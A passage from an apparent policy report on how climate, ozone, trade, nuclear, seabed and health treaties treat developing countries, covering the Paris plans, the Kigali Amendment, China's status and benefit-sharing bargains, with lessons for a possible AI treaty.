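The International Court of Justice held that, despite this wording, a government may not put whatever it likes in its plan. Each party must use due diligence, meaning the care reasonably expected of a state with its means. The standard is stricter for states that have contributed more to climate change or can do more about it. Together, the plans must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

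The court also interpreted the words that the United States and China had added to CBDR. In its view, they do not alter the core of the principle but reflect the fact that a state's status as developed or developing can change. The court accepted that Article 9 sets no amount of finance but held that developed countries must still provide enough to serve the treaty's goals.

The phrase "taken together" is the weak point. If the plans add up to too little, some of them presumably fall short of the legal standard, but the court gave no formula for dividing the shortfall, so any government can reply that its own share was fair and somebody else's was not. The opinion is not binding, though national courts may well use it. It matters most for states outside the agreement, because the court found that customary law obliges every state to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not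 it has joined a treaty.

### Plans that depend on payment

Many developing countries submit an unconditional target, which they promise to meet on their own, and a conditional target, which they would meet with foreign money and technology. Indonesia's 2022 plan for 2030, for example, measures both targets against "business as usual", the government's projection of emissions without climate measures.

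| | Cut from business as usual | Emissions in 2030, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | – | 2.87 |
| Unconditional target | 31.89% | 1.95 |
| Conditional target | 43.20% | 1.63 |

Indonesia is therefore offering to cut about 0.32 billion tonnes more a year if donors provide support. But even this conditional target allows emissions to rise by about a fifth from their 2010 level of roughly 1.33 billion tonnes. A government that projects higher growth in emissions can promise a larger percentage cut without doing any more to reduce them.

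Unlike the Multilateral Fund, the Paris system has no committee that checks the cost of the extra cut, and no donor has to pay for it. If the money never comes, the country can keep to its lower target and nobody is clearly in breach. A country that expects aid also has some reason to move cheap measures it would have taken anyway into the conditional part of its target. This is a version of the hold-out problem in which the country holds back part of its effort instead of its membership.

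The conditional parts of countries' plans make a fairly small difference to projected global warming. UNEP (2025) projected warming of up to 2.5°C if countries carried out only the unconditional parts, and up to 2.3°C if they carried out the conditional parts as well.

### Late plans and projected warming

The Paris Agreement has 194 parties, including the European Union. Iran, Libya, Yemen and the United States are the only members of the UN climate convention that are not parties to the agreement.

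Countries have been less reliable about submitting plans, the simplest of their binding duties. New NDCs, with targets for 2035, were due in February 2025, and 95 per cent of countries missed the deadline, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*. By 30 September, 60 parties accounting for 63 per cent of world emissions had submitted or announced a target. By 9 November, the day before that year's climate conference, 113 parties had submitted plans, and Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025) put their share of 2019 emissions at about 69 per cent. The two counts use slightly different rules, but the parties added between them were evidently mostly small emitters.

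About a third of countries still had no new plan in October 2026, going by the summary of UNEP's 2026 assessment in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The same summary compares the new plans with the cuts that two temperature goals would require, all measured from 2025 levels:

| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New national plans, fully carried out | 5–8% | 11–15% |
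| Keeping warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Smallest possible overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

On the emissions path in the last row, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and have about a 50 per cent chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Countries' plans would leave emissions in 2035 16 billion tonnes above that path, even if donors paid for every conditional target. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025.

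UNEP expects up to 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their plans. Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, gives almost the same figures, 2.7°C and 2.6°C, in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). It concludes that the 2035 plans failed to improve the outlook and that collective action has stalled for five years. UNEP's projections got worse between 2025 and 2026, which UNEP attributes to the American withdrawal and revised emissions data, according to Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026). The article adds that the latest plans made a negligible difference.

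The longer trend is more favourable. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming. It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the agreement. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even optimistic forecasts, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but governments might have adopted many of those policies without a treaty. Because almost every country joined, researchers cannot make the kind of comparison they used to test Kyoto.

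### The $100 billion and $300 billion goals

According to the OECD, developed countries mobilized $83.3 billion for developing countries in 2020, the deadline for the Copenhagen goal of $100 billion. They first met the goal in 2022, with $115.9 billion. Roughly two-thirds of the public money was in loans, which the OECD counts at face value. A $100 million loan at near-market rates is worth far less than $100 million to the country that receives it.

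At the Baku conference in November 2024, the parties set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, again from public and private sources, with developed countries taking the lead. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion. The agreed text includes that figure only as a sum that "all actors" should work towards. India's delegate called the deal an optical illusion moments after the conference adopted it. It is too early to judge delivery.

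Neither goal assigns a share to any country, so each developed country can say that it has done its part under the Paris Agreement even if the total falls short. Under the Multilateral Fund, the other parties can see how much a donor owes when it falls behind.

Smaller climate funds seem to be in a worse position. Donors at the November 2026 conference pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports that by then 119 developing countries had asked the fund that compensates for climate damage for a total of $2.8 billion.

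### The American withdrawals

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first exit, under Donald Trump, took effect in November 2020, and Joe Biden brought the country back three months later. The second took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after Trump's new administration notified the UN, according to United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). The withdrawal made a Biden-era pledge to cut emissions by 61 to 66 per cent by 2035 irrelevant. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the gap between what governments promise and what their policies will achieve seemed to narrow in 2026, largely because UNEP had stopped counting the American pledge.

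This time the United States is also leaving the parent treaty, the UN climate convention. It gave notice on 27 February 2026, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives the effective date as 27 February 2027. No other country has announced such a withdrawal, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. The administration left the Green Climate Fund, which finances projects in developing countries, at the same time. AP puts the American share of all carbon dioxide emitted since 1850 at nearly a quarter. Under a historical reading of CBDR, the United States therefore owes the most, but it will soon have no duties under any UN climate treaty.

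Returning may be harder for the United States than it was in 2021. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026), so a future president would have to rejoin both. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 vote still counts. Some experts think a president could easily rejoin, while others believe the Senate would have to approve it again by a two-thirds majority (Sengupta, *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out?*).

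No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Even Argentina, whose president is close to Trump, has stayed in, according to The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026). When Canada left Kyoto, it escaped a binding target that it was about to miss. A member of the Paris Agreement that regrets its target can simply miss it, so a government has little reason to leave unless it objects to the treaty on principle. The light duties that keep other members in also made leaving easy for the United States, which faced no trade restrictions like those the Montreal Protocol imposed on outsiders.

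### The Antalya conference, November 2026

The first climate conference held after the American exit took effect was in Antalya, Turkey. It ran about two days over and ended on 22 November without an overall political statement. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the last draft, which did not mention fossil fuels. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* gives a different account from officials of the Turkish presidency, which had an obvious interest in spreading the blame. They said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade.

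"Collapse" is probably too strong a word. The parties adopted 46 separate decisions. Mynet's *Antalya'da düzenlenen COP31 sona erdi* also notes that most of these conferences have ended without such a statement, which became customary only in 2021. But the work programme on cutting emissions ended without a decision too, after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft.

Rich and poor countries were on both sides of the argument about fossil fuels, but the dispute over money still set developing countries against developed ones. Developing countries wanted a two-year programme centred on Article 9.1, the developed countries' duty to pay, and the EU and others resisted. The parties agreed on a broader programme of workshops and reports. Libnanews' *COP31* notes that it adds no money and leaves the existing finance goal unchanged. A year earlier the parties had promised to triple the money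 for adapting to climate change by 2035, but in Antalya they could not agree on the starting figure, so the target amount remains undefined.

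## When developing countries become the largest producers, 2016 to 2026

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries later deadlines in 1987, when they used few of the controlled chemicals. By 2016 China and India were the two largest producers of HFCs, the main replacements for those chemicals, and both were still treated as developing countries. Ending such treatment when a country grows rich or becomes a large producer is known as graduation. The protocol's threshold of 0.3 kilograms per person might have triggered graduation, but it counts only CFCs and halons, so a country can become the world's largest producer of HFCs without getting any closer to it. Every party has already agreed to give up CFCs and halons.

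### The Kigali Amendment's two groups

HFCs do not deplete ozone, but many of them trap over a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2009 Micronesia proposed controlling them under the protocol. China, India and Brazil blocked the talks for several years, arguing that greenhouse gases belonged under the climate treaties. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, responded in Dialogue Earth's *The world's governments saved the ozone layer* that it had been reasonable to ask rich countries to act first when they made nearly all the CFCs, but that most HFC production was heading for China and other developing countries.

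The parties agreed to cut HFCs in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. For the first time, the protocol's timetable divided developing countries into two groups:

| | Industrial countries | Developing countries, Group 1 | Developing countries, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base level: average HFC use in | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Plus this share of the HCFC base level | 15% | 65% | 65% |
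| Freeze | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Second cut | 40% in 2024 | 30% in 2035 | 20% in 2037 |
| Third cut | 70% in 2029 | 50% in 2040 | 30% in 2042 |
| Final cut | 85% in 2036 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

China and most other developing countries are in Group 1. UNEP's *Article 5 Parties* lists ten members of Group 2: India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain). The parties asked their technical panel to review whether to delay Group 2's freeze by another two years. Five former Soviet states also have a slightly easier timetable than other industrial countries.

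The official reason for the second group is heat. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), some alternatives to HFCs work less well in very hot countries, so these countries were expected to need longer to find replacements. But heat cannot be the whole explanation, since Chad and Sudan are also very hot and are in Group 1. The grouping does not follow income either. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates once had to follow the industrial countries' timetable, but they now count as developing countries and have the latest deadlines.

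The freeze is also looser than it looks. Suppose a Group 1 country's HFC use averaged 100 units in 2020 to 2022 and its base level for HCFCs, the older refrigerants that HFCs are replacing, was 80. Its HFC limit is:

100 + (0.65 × 80) = 152

The country can increase its HFC use by half before the freeze constrains it. Even after the first cut in 2029, its limit will be about 137. The campaign group EIA (2026) reports that 82 per cent of the national plans so far let HFC use grow until at least 2029.

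Using recent or future years as the base also rewards countries for using more HFCs in those years. India and the rest of Group 2 have had this incentive since 2024. In Group 1, the pandemic instead reduced some countries' HFC use in the base years, which left them with limits they could not meet. In 2023 the parties put off any compliance action against eight of these countries, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023).

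Still, the early results are fairly good. By July 2026, 173 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, and almost all Group 1 countries had met the freeze. HFC production and use in developing countries peaked in 2022 and then fell, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat calls a significant achievement because those countries did not yet face a limit. But 2022 was the last base year for Group 1, so some of the fall may have come from producers who had raised their output to secure a larger allowance and then stopped.

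### Why China and India parted ways

China and India had coordinated their positions since the protocol began. In the HFC talks, China supported roughly half of India's statements until the late 2013 meeting, when it supported none. Yang (2023), in *Growing Apart*, explains the split by comparing the two countries' industries and political systems, using interviews and observation at the protocol's meetings from 2017 to 2019.

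China's manufacturers depended on exports. They sold about a third of the air conditioners and nearly a quarter of the refrigerators traded worldwide, and their home market was no longer growing quickly. Rich countries were starting to turn away from HFCs. In 2011 the European Union banned the most common one from the air conditioning of new car models. Chinese chemical companies formed partnerships with the Western companies that held patents on the substitutes, and appliance makers converted production lines to propane. By 2015 they could make four to five million propane air conditioners a year.

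India's companies sold mainly at home, where they expected demand to grow by 10 to 12 per cent a year. The country's largest HFC producer tripled its capacity in 2014. These companies had little to gain from switching early, and they had some reason to wait because patents on an important substitute would start to expire in about 2025.

The two governments also treated their industries differently. In June 2013 China agreed with the United States to phase down HFCs under the protocol, which surprised Chinese companies and scientists. The industries that made or used most of China's HFCs wanted a freeze in 2027 to 2029, or at least after 2024, but the government accepted 2024. One of Yang's interviewees said that China was a responsible world power and that economics sometimes had to give way to politics.

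India moved more slowly and consulted more widely. Its environment ministry resisted a similar agreement with the United States in 2013, and India accepted HFC limits only in September 2014, a few months after Narendra Modi became prime minister. It then proposed a freeze in 2031 and asked donors to pay the full cost of conversion, not just the incremental cost. Indian research groups argued that an earlier switch would be affordable, while manufacturers asked for more time. The final freeze date, 2028, fell between the two positions.

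Yang's account of the industries is convincing, but comparing China and India can't show whether trade or politics mattered more, since the two countries differ in both. American diplomacy probably had some effect too. In 2014 the United States linked possible investment in India's power sector to an agreement on climate change. Indian officials also worried that China would get the new markets, technology and aid first.

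Some Indian groups had argued for years that China was too developed to get the same treatment as India. The Kigali Amendment partly reflected this view, giving India four more years than China before its freeze. It created a group with easier terms for India, but China kept its status as a developing country.

### The US Senate asks for China's removal

The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than it needed. The resolution, printed in the Congressional Record (2022), declared that China "is not a developing country". It also required the secretary of state to propose removing China from the Montreal Protocol's list of developing countries before the parties met in 2023.

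The Senate added this text by 96 votes to 0, according to the Office of Senator Sullivan's *Sullivan, Barrasso Introduce Bill to End China’s Unfair Advantage* (2022). Sullivan, a Republican from Alaska, complained that China had nearly ten years longer than the United States to complete its cuts. He and two colleagues had first wanted to make approval depend on China losing its status. The version that passed only required the government to request this change, so the United States could ratify even if the request failed. This was much weaker than the Senate's 1997 resolution, which had opposed any climate agreement without dated commitments from developing countries.

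The United States submitted the proposal for the October 2023 meeting in Nairobi. Its delegate argued that China had become the world's second-largest economy and the largest producer and consumer of the controlled chemicals, and that earlier meetings had reclassified other countries. China replied that those countries had asked for the change themselves, and that no party had ever tried to reclassify another. It also argued that status under the protocol depends on historical responsibility, and that developed countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer.

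These arguments largely fail to address each other, because one side was counting current production and the other past emissions. China seems to have had the better procedural case. According to UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023), the parties decided in 1992 not to adopt general criteria for developing-country status and to consider each country's application individually. They never set out a procedure for reclassifying a developing country as developed against its will. The United States had a stronger argument on substance, since a grace period for the largest producer delays a large part of the cuts.

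Many other developing countries sided with China. Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau said that countries should nominate themselves for reclassification, and the Gambia called the proposal "trivial politicking", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023). One delegate warned that many other developing countries could be next. The proposal named only China, but the fear was reasonable because Singapore and Saudi Arabia also had developing-country status, and any test based on income would have reclassified them before China.

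The parties left the item in square brackets on the agenda, meaning they had not agreed to discuss it, and the full meeting never returned to it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that most participants believed "we will not discuss it for a long time". China's status did not change at the 2024 meeting either. *No more taxpayer dollars for environmental treaties* (2024), from CEI, an American free-market group that opposes such treaties, concluded that asking was not enough and that Congress should withhold money.

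### CFC-11 from eastern China

A grace period is useful only if countries stop the exempted activity when it ends. The grace period for CFCs ended in 2010, and countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, since 2006. Without substantial new emissions, the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere should have fallen at a predictable rate.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka and colleagues, 2018) compared that prediction with air measurements from remote stations around the world. After 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as before. Montzka and colleagues calculated that annual emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, so the source was probably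 in the north, and measurements in Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia.

Remote stations measure the global total well but are poor at locating a source. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used data from two stations much closer to the suspected region, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. When the wind blew from a polluting area, the stations recorded a spike in CFC-11. The researchers then used wind models to trace many such spikes back to their likely sources. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

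This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The rest might have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries, but much of the world had no station close enough to detect the source.

EIA had meanwhile questioned Chinese foam manufacturers, and in July 2018 it reported that companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal producers, but said it had found only small operations. The protocol's parties adopted a decision on CFC-11 at their 2019 meeting, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 31 October* (2022) lists it among that meeting's most important decisions.

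Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park et al., 2021) used the same two stations and estimated that the region emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019. That was 10,000 tonnes less than the yearly average for 2014 to 2017, and slightly below the level before the increase began. However, foam made during those years may still contain up to 112,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which will leak out slowly.

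The timing suggests that exposure and Chinese enforcement stopped most of the production, though nobody has shown how much each contributed. Some foam makers still went back to CFC-11 when it saved them money, even though Chinese companies had received more than $1 billion from the Multilateral Fund by 2012, over a third of all its payments. Measurements were essential for detecting the illegal production because it did not appear in official reports.

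Monitoring has been less successful with HFC-23, the waste gas from HCFC-22 plants. Measured emissions are 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes higher than reports and estimates can explain, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Yang puts the gas's warming effect at 14,800 times that of carbon dioxide, so the gap is equivalent to about 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The gap has been wide since about 2015, when the market in Clean Development Mechanism credits for destroying HFC-23 ended. The protocol's technical panel noted the coincidence but called any link speculative.

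### Developing status at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) does not define "developing country". Each member declares its own status, and a developing member can claim "special and differential treatment", which includes longer deadlines, lighter duties and technical help. Other members may object when a country uses a particular provision, but nobody can remove its status. Only the least developed countries are identified externally, through a UN list that the WTO uses.

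A country that declares itself developing at the World Trade Organization is not guaranteed every benefit of that status. When China joined in 2001, other members bargained with it over individual terms. Most developing countries may exclude certain farm subsidies worth up to 10 per cent of production from their limits, and developed countries may exclude up to 5 per cent. China had to accept 8.5 per cent.

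In 2019 the United States proposed denying special treatment in future negotiations to any country that met one of four tests, such as membership of the G20 or a share of at least 0.5 per cent of world goods trade. China, India and many others rejected the proposal. But Brazil and South Korea, under American pressure, agreed that year to stop seeking such treatment in new negotiations.

China took a similar step on 23 September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced at a meeting in New York that China would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. Chinese trade officials added that China was still a developing country.

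China kept its developing-country status and whatever rights it already had under existing WTO agreements, but promised not to ask for easier terms in agreements not yet concluded. The immediate effect was probably small, since China had already declined some of these benefits, including the 2022 waiver of patent rules for Covid-19 vaccines. The promise could matter more in future talks on farm or fishing subsidies, where an exemption for China would leave out a very large producer.

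The announcement applied only to the WTO and did not change China's deadlines under the Kigali Amendment or its position in the climate talks. It also set no precedent for other countries to decide China's status. But it separated developing-country status from the benefits that come with it, which the American proposal in Nairobi had treated as a single question. A country can voluntarily give up an exemption and still call itself a developing country, which is politically much easier than accepting a new label from a rival.

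### A developing country with frontier AI

China negotiates alongside the G77 at the UN and is also one of the two main countries developing frontier AI. A treaty that exempted developing countries from limits on AI would therefore exempt China, unless the exemption depended on a compute threshold rather than on whether a country calls itself developing.

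## Promised benefits in nuclear, seabed, trade and health treaties, 1968 to 2026

The ozone and climate treaties mainly offered poorer countries time and money. The nuclear, seabed, trade and health treaties offered them things that a few states or companies controlled, such as reactors, mining technology or vaccines. An AI treaty would make a similar offer if it included benefit-sharing, which means giving other countries access to AI systems or computing, or a share of the income from AI.

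### The nuclear bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material.

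In return, Article IV promises these states the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Neither article sets an amount, a deadline or a penalty. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must conclude disarmament talks, not just hold them. But when the Marshall Islands sued Britain, India and Pakistan over disarmament, the court dismissed the cases in 2016 without ruling on their substance.

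The NPT reverses the Montreal pattern. The ozone treaty required heavy users to cut first, gave latecomers ten more years, and required everyone to reach zero eventually. The NPT let states that already had nuclear weapons keep them for an unstated time, while latecomers had to renounce them at once. It also has no way for a state to move from the non-nuclear group to the nuclear one, so India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by disarming.

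India called the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory and never joined. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out. France and China did not join until 1992, although the terms favoured them. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Almost every other state is a party.

The promised technology probably explains only a small part of that membership. A state without nuclear weapons benefits considerably when inspectors confirm that its neighbours have none either, even if nobody sells it a reactor. Many members could not have built nuclear weapons anyway, and others had American or Soviet protection. Proposals that model AI governance on the NPT therefore can't assume that countries joined because they were offered peaceful technology.

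The technology arrived, but unevenly. The IAEA helps countries with cancer treatment, crop breeding and reactor safety, funded largely by voluntary contributions. IAEA members can get this help without joining the NPT, and Pakistan has received it. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting countries, exempted India from its main restriction on nuclear trade. India thus kept its nuclear weapons and still got much of the benefit that the treaty had promised to states without them.

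Exporting countries tightened their controls after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Developing countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty objected that these controls took back part of what Article IV had offered them.

Disarmament has gone backwards recently. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The total was down from a peak of roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s, though the end of the Cold War explains much of the fall. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

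In May 2026 the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), a Japanese news agency report, dates the last success to 2010 and attributes the 2026 failure to differences over disarmament. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, instead blames a deadlock over Iran. Geo News reports that negotiators had removed text on both issues from the draft, namely a statement that Iran was breaching its obligations and a direct call for Russia and the United States to start talks on replacing New START. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, reports that disputes over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses all persisted six months later.

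Even so, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty. In 2017, states tired of waiting for disarmament negotiated a separate ban on nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

### Seabed mining: the terms of 1982 and 1994

In the 1970s, mining companies hoped to collect potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese from the deep ocean floor. No country owns the floor beyond national waters, and only companies from a few industrial states could reach it. Developing countries wanted to settle their share before mining began.

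Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared deep-seabed minerals to be the "common heritage of mankind". It created an International Seabed Authority to license miners, and a public company, the Enterprise, to mine for the benefit of all parties. Licence applicants had to propose two sites of equal estimated value, and the Authority would reserve one of them for the Enterprise or a developing country.

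Under one option in the convention, a mining company also owed the Authority 5 per cent of the market value of its metals for the first ten years of production and 12 per cent after that. A company producing $500 million of metal a year would have paid $25 million a year at first and $60 million a year later.

The technology clause went further than anything developing countries later obtained in the ozone negotiations. If the Enterprise, or a developing country mining a reserved site, could not buy suitable equipment on the open market, a contracted miner had to supply it with the miner's own equipment on "fair and reasonable commercial terms". This promise was enforceable because the duty was part of the mining contract, which the Authority could suspend in serious cases.

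The convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. The American government objected to compulsory technology transfer, to limits on production and to its lack of a secure say in the Authority's decisions. Several industrial states passed their own seabed mining laws and agreed to respect one another's claims. In November 1993 the convention received the last of the 60 ratifications it needed, nearly all of them from developing countries. The states that were supposed to supply the technology and most of the Enterprise's money had not joined.

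In July 1994, a few months before the convention took effect, governments adopted an agreement that rewrote Part XI:

| | 1982 terms | 1994 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must supply it if the market does not | The Authority may ask miners to cooperate |
| Payments | Rates fixed in the convention | Rates left for later, in line with mining on land |
| The Enterprise | Parties must help finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; joint ventures first |
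| Decisions | Industrial states could not be sure of blocking them | Groups of states, including large consumers of the metals, can block them |

Germany joined in 1994, Japan in 1996 and Britain in 1997, and the convention now has about 170 parties. The new terms removed an obstacle, but industrial countries had also wanted the rest of the convention, including its rules on navigation and fishing. Developing countries had less to lose by then, because metal prices had fallen and nobody expected mining to start soon.

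The United States still did not join, although it had pressed hardest for the rewriting. President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, bypassing the Authority.

By then the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts, but no company had begun commercial mining, so there was no revenue to share. The reserved sites remained after the rewriting, and companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga hold contracts for some of them. But a Canadian company owns both companies, so much of any profit would go abroad.

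### The Trade Facilitation Agreement's three categories

In December 2013 the members of the WTO agreed on about three dozen measures to speed goods through customs. For example, governments should publish their rules online, process documents before a ship arrives and set up a single window, where traders submit all their paperwork once. Developed countries had to apply every measure from the day the agreement took effect, 22 February 2017. Each developing country sorts the measures for itself:

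| Category | When the duty begins |
|---|---|
| A | At once, or a year later for a least developed country |
| B | On a later date that the country chooses |
| C | On a later date, and only after the country has received help to build its capacity |

China notified its category A measures in 2014, and they covered nearly 95 per cent of the provisions. The four measures it left out were publishing average release times for goods, the single window, duty relief for goods that cross the border temporarily or for processing, and customs cooperation with other countries. It put these in category B, with an implementation date of February 2020, and reported early that year that it had completed them. It placed nothing in category C, so it claimed extra time as a developing country but no aid.

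Bangladesh, a least developed country, spread its commitments much more evenly, with roughly a third in category A, somewhat more in B and about a quarter in C. The WTO did not have to decide how developed either country was. Letting countries categorize their own commitments worked reasonably well because a country that delays these measures mostly hurts its own traders.

Suppose a least developed country puts the single window in category C. It tells the other members what help it needs, finds a donor and sets a date. If the software is late, it can extend the date by up to three years without anyone's permission. If it still can't comply, a group of five independent experts examines why. Meanwhile, other members cannot bring a WTO case against it over the single window for up to two years.

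All this rests on a rule in Article 13 that a country lacking the necessary capacity need not implement a measure until it has acquired that capacity. UNEP's head proposed much the same link between duties and aid for the Montreal Protocol in 1990, but the parties weakened it, whereas the trade negotiators kept it. Donors still promise only to "facilitate" assistance on mutually agreed terms, so a poor country can't demand a particular sum, but it doesn't have to implement the measure if the help never arrives.

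India held up the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which covers customs procedures, in July 2014. It refused to adopt the text that would add the agreement to the WTO's rules until members dealt with its food-subsidy programme, which had nothing to do with customs. India held out until that November, when it got firmer protection for its grain stocks.

More than 150 of the WTO's 166 members have ratified the agreement. By the mid-2020s, members had reached the start dates for about four-fifths of their commitments, but the share was much lower in the least developed countries. These figures rely largely on governments' own reports. The agreement still has the best delivery record of the four bargains, although its task was the easiest. WTO economists estimated in 2015 that full implementation would cut trade costs by about 14 per cent on average, so donors' exporters stood to gain from the aid.

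### Pathogens for vaccines, 2007 to 2025

Vaccine makers need samples of a new virus, or at least its genetic sequence, and an outbreak may begin in a country with no vaccine industry. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO), objecting that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesia could not afford. In 2011 WHO members set up a framework for pandemic influenza, under which companies that receive samples sign contracts reserving part of their future vaccines, or other help, for the WHO. The contracts remain untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since.

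The framework did not cover the coronavirus. Developing countries shared samples quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic but were last in line for vaccines (Cullinan 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). They wanted the terms for the next exchange of samples and vaccines put in writing beforehand.

The Pandemic Agreement gives developing countries part of what they wanted. Article 12 puts the sharing of pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing" ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, tests and treatments as it makes them. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these products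 according to risk and need.

Legally binding contracts with the WHO would require manufacturers to provide a fixed share of production, which was one of developing countries' main requests, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). These countries gained less on technology transfer. The last dispute before agreement was whether it should be strictly voluntary, and the final text promotes it only "as mutually agreed". Third World Network complains that most of the agreement outside Article 12 relies on voluntary commitments.

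A World Health Assembly committee approved the agreement in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The full assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. *After 4 years of negotiations, World Health Assembly adopts toothless Pandemic Agreement* (2025), from the socialist news site WSWS, adds that 59 countries, including the United States, were absent from the committee vote.

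No country can join the pandemic agreement yet, because it opens for signature only after governments adopt an annex setting out the details of Article 12. It then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement* (2025).

### Why the annex was still unfinished in November 2026

Governments missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year. After a ninth round of talks, they reported significant progress on 13 November but had no final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds, in January, February and March 2027, before the World Health Assembly in May.

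The argument is mostly about contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 countries, led by the Africa Group and a 33-member alliance called the Group for Equity, proposed standard contracts that would make access to pathogens conditional on enforceable benefits. They also want companies to pay subscriptions and license production in developing countries.

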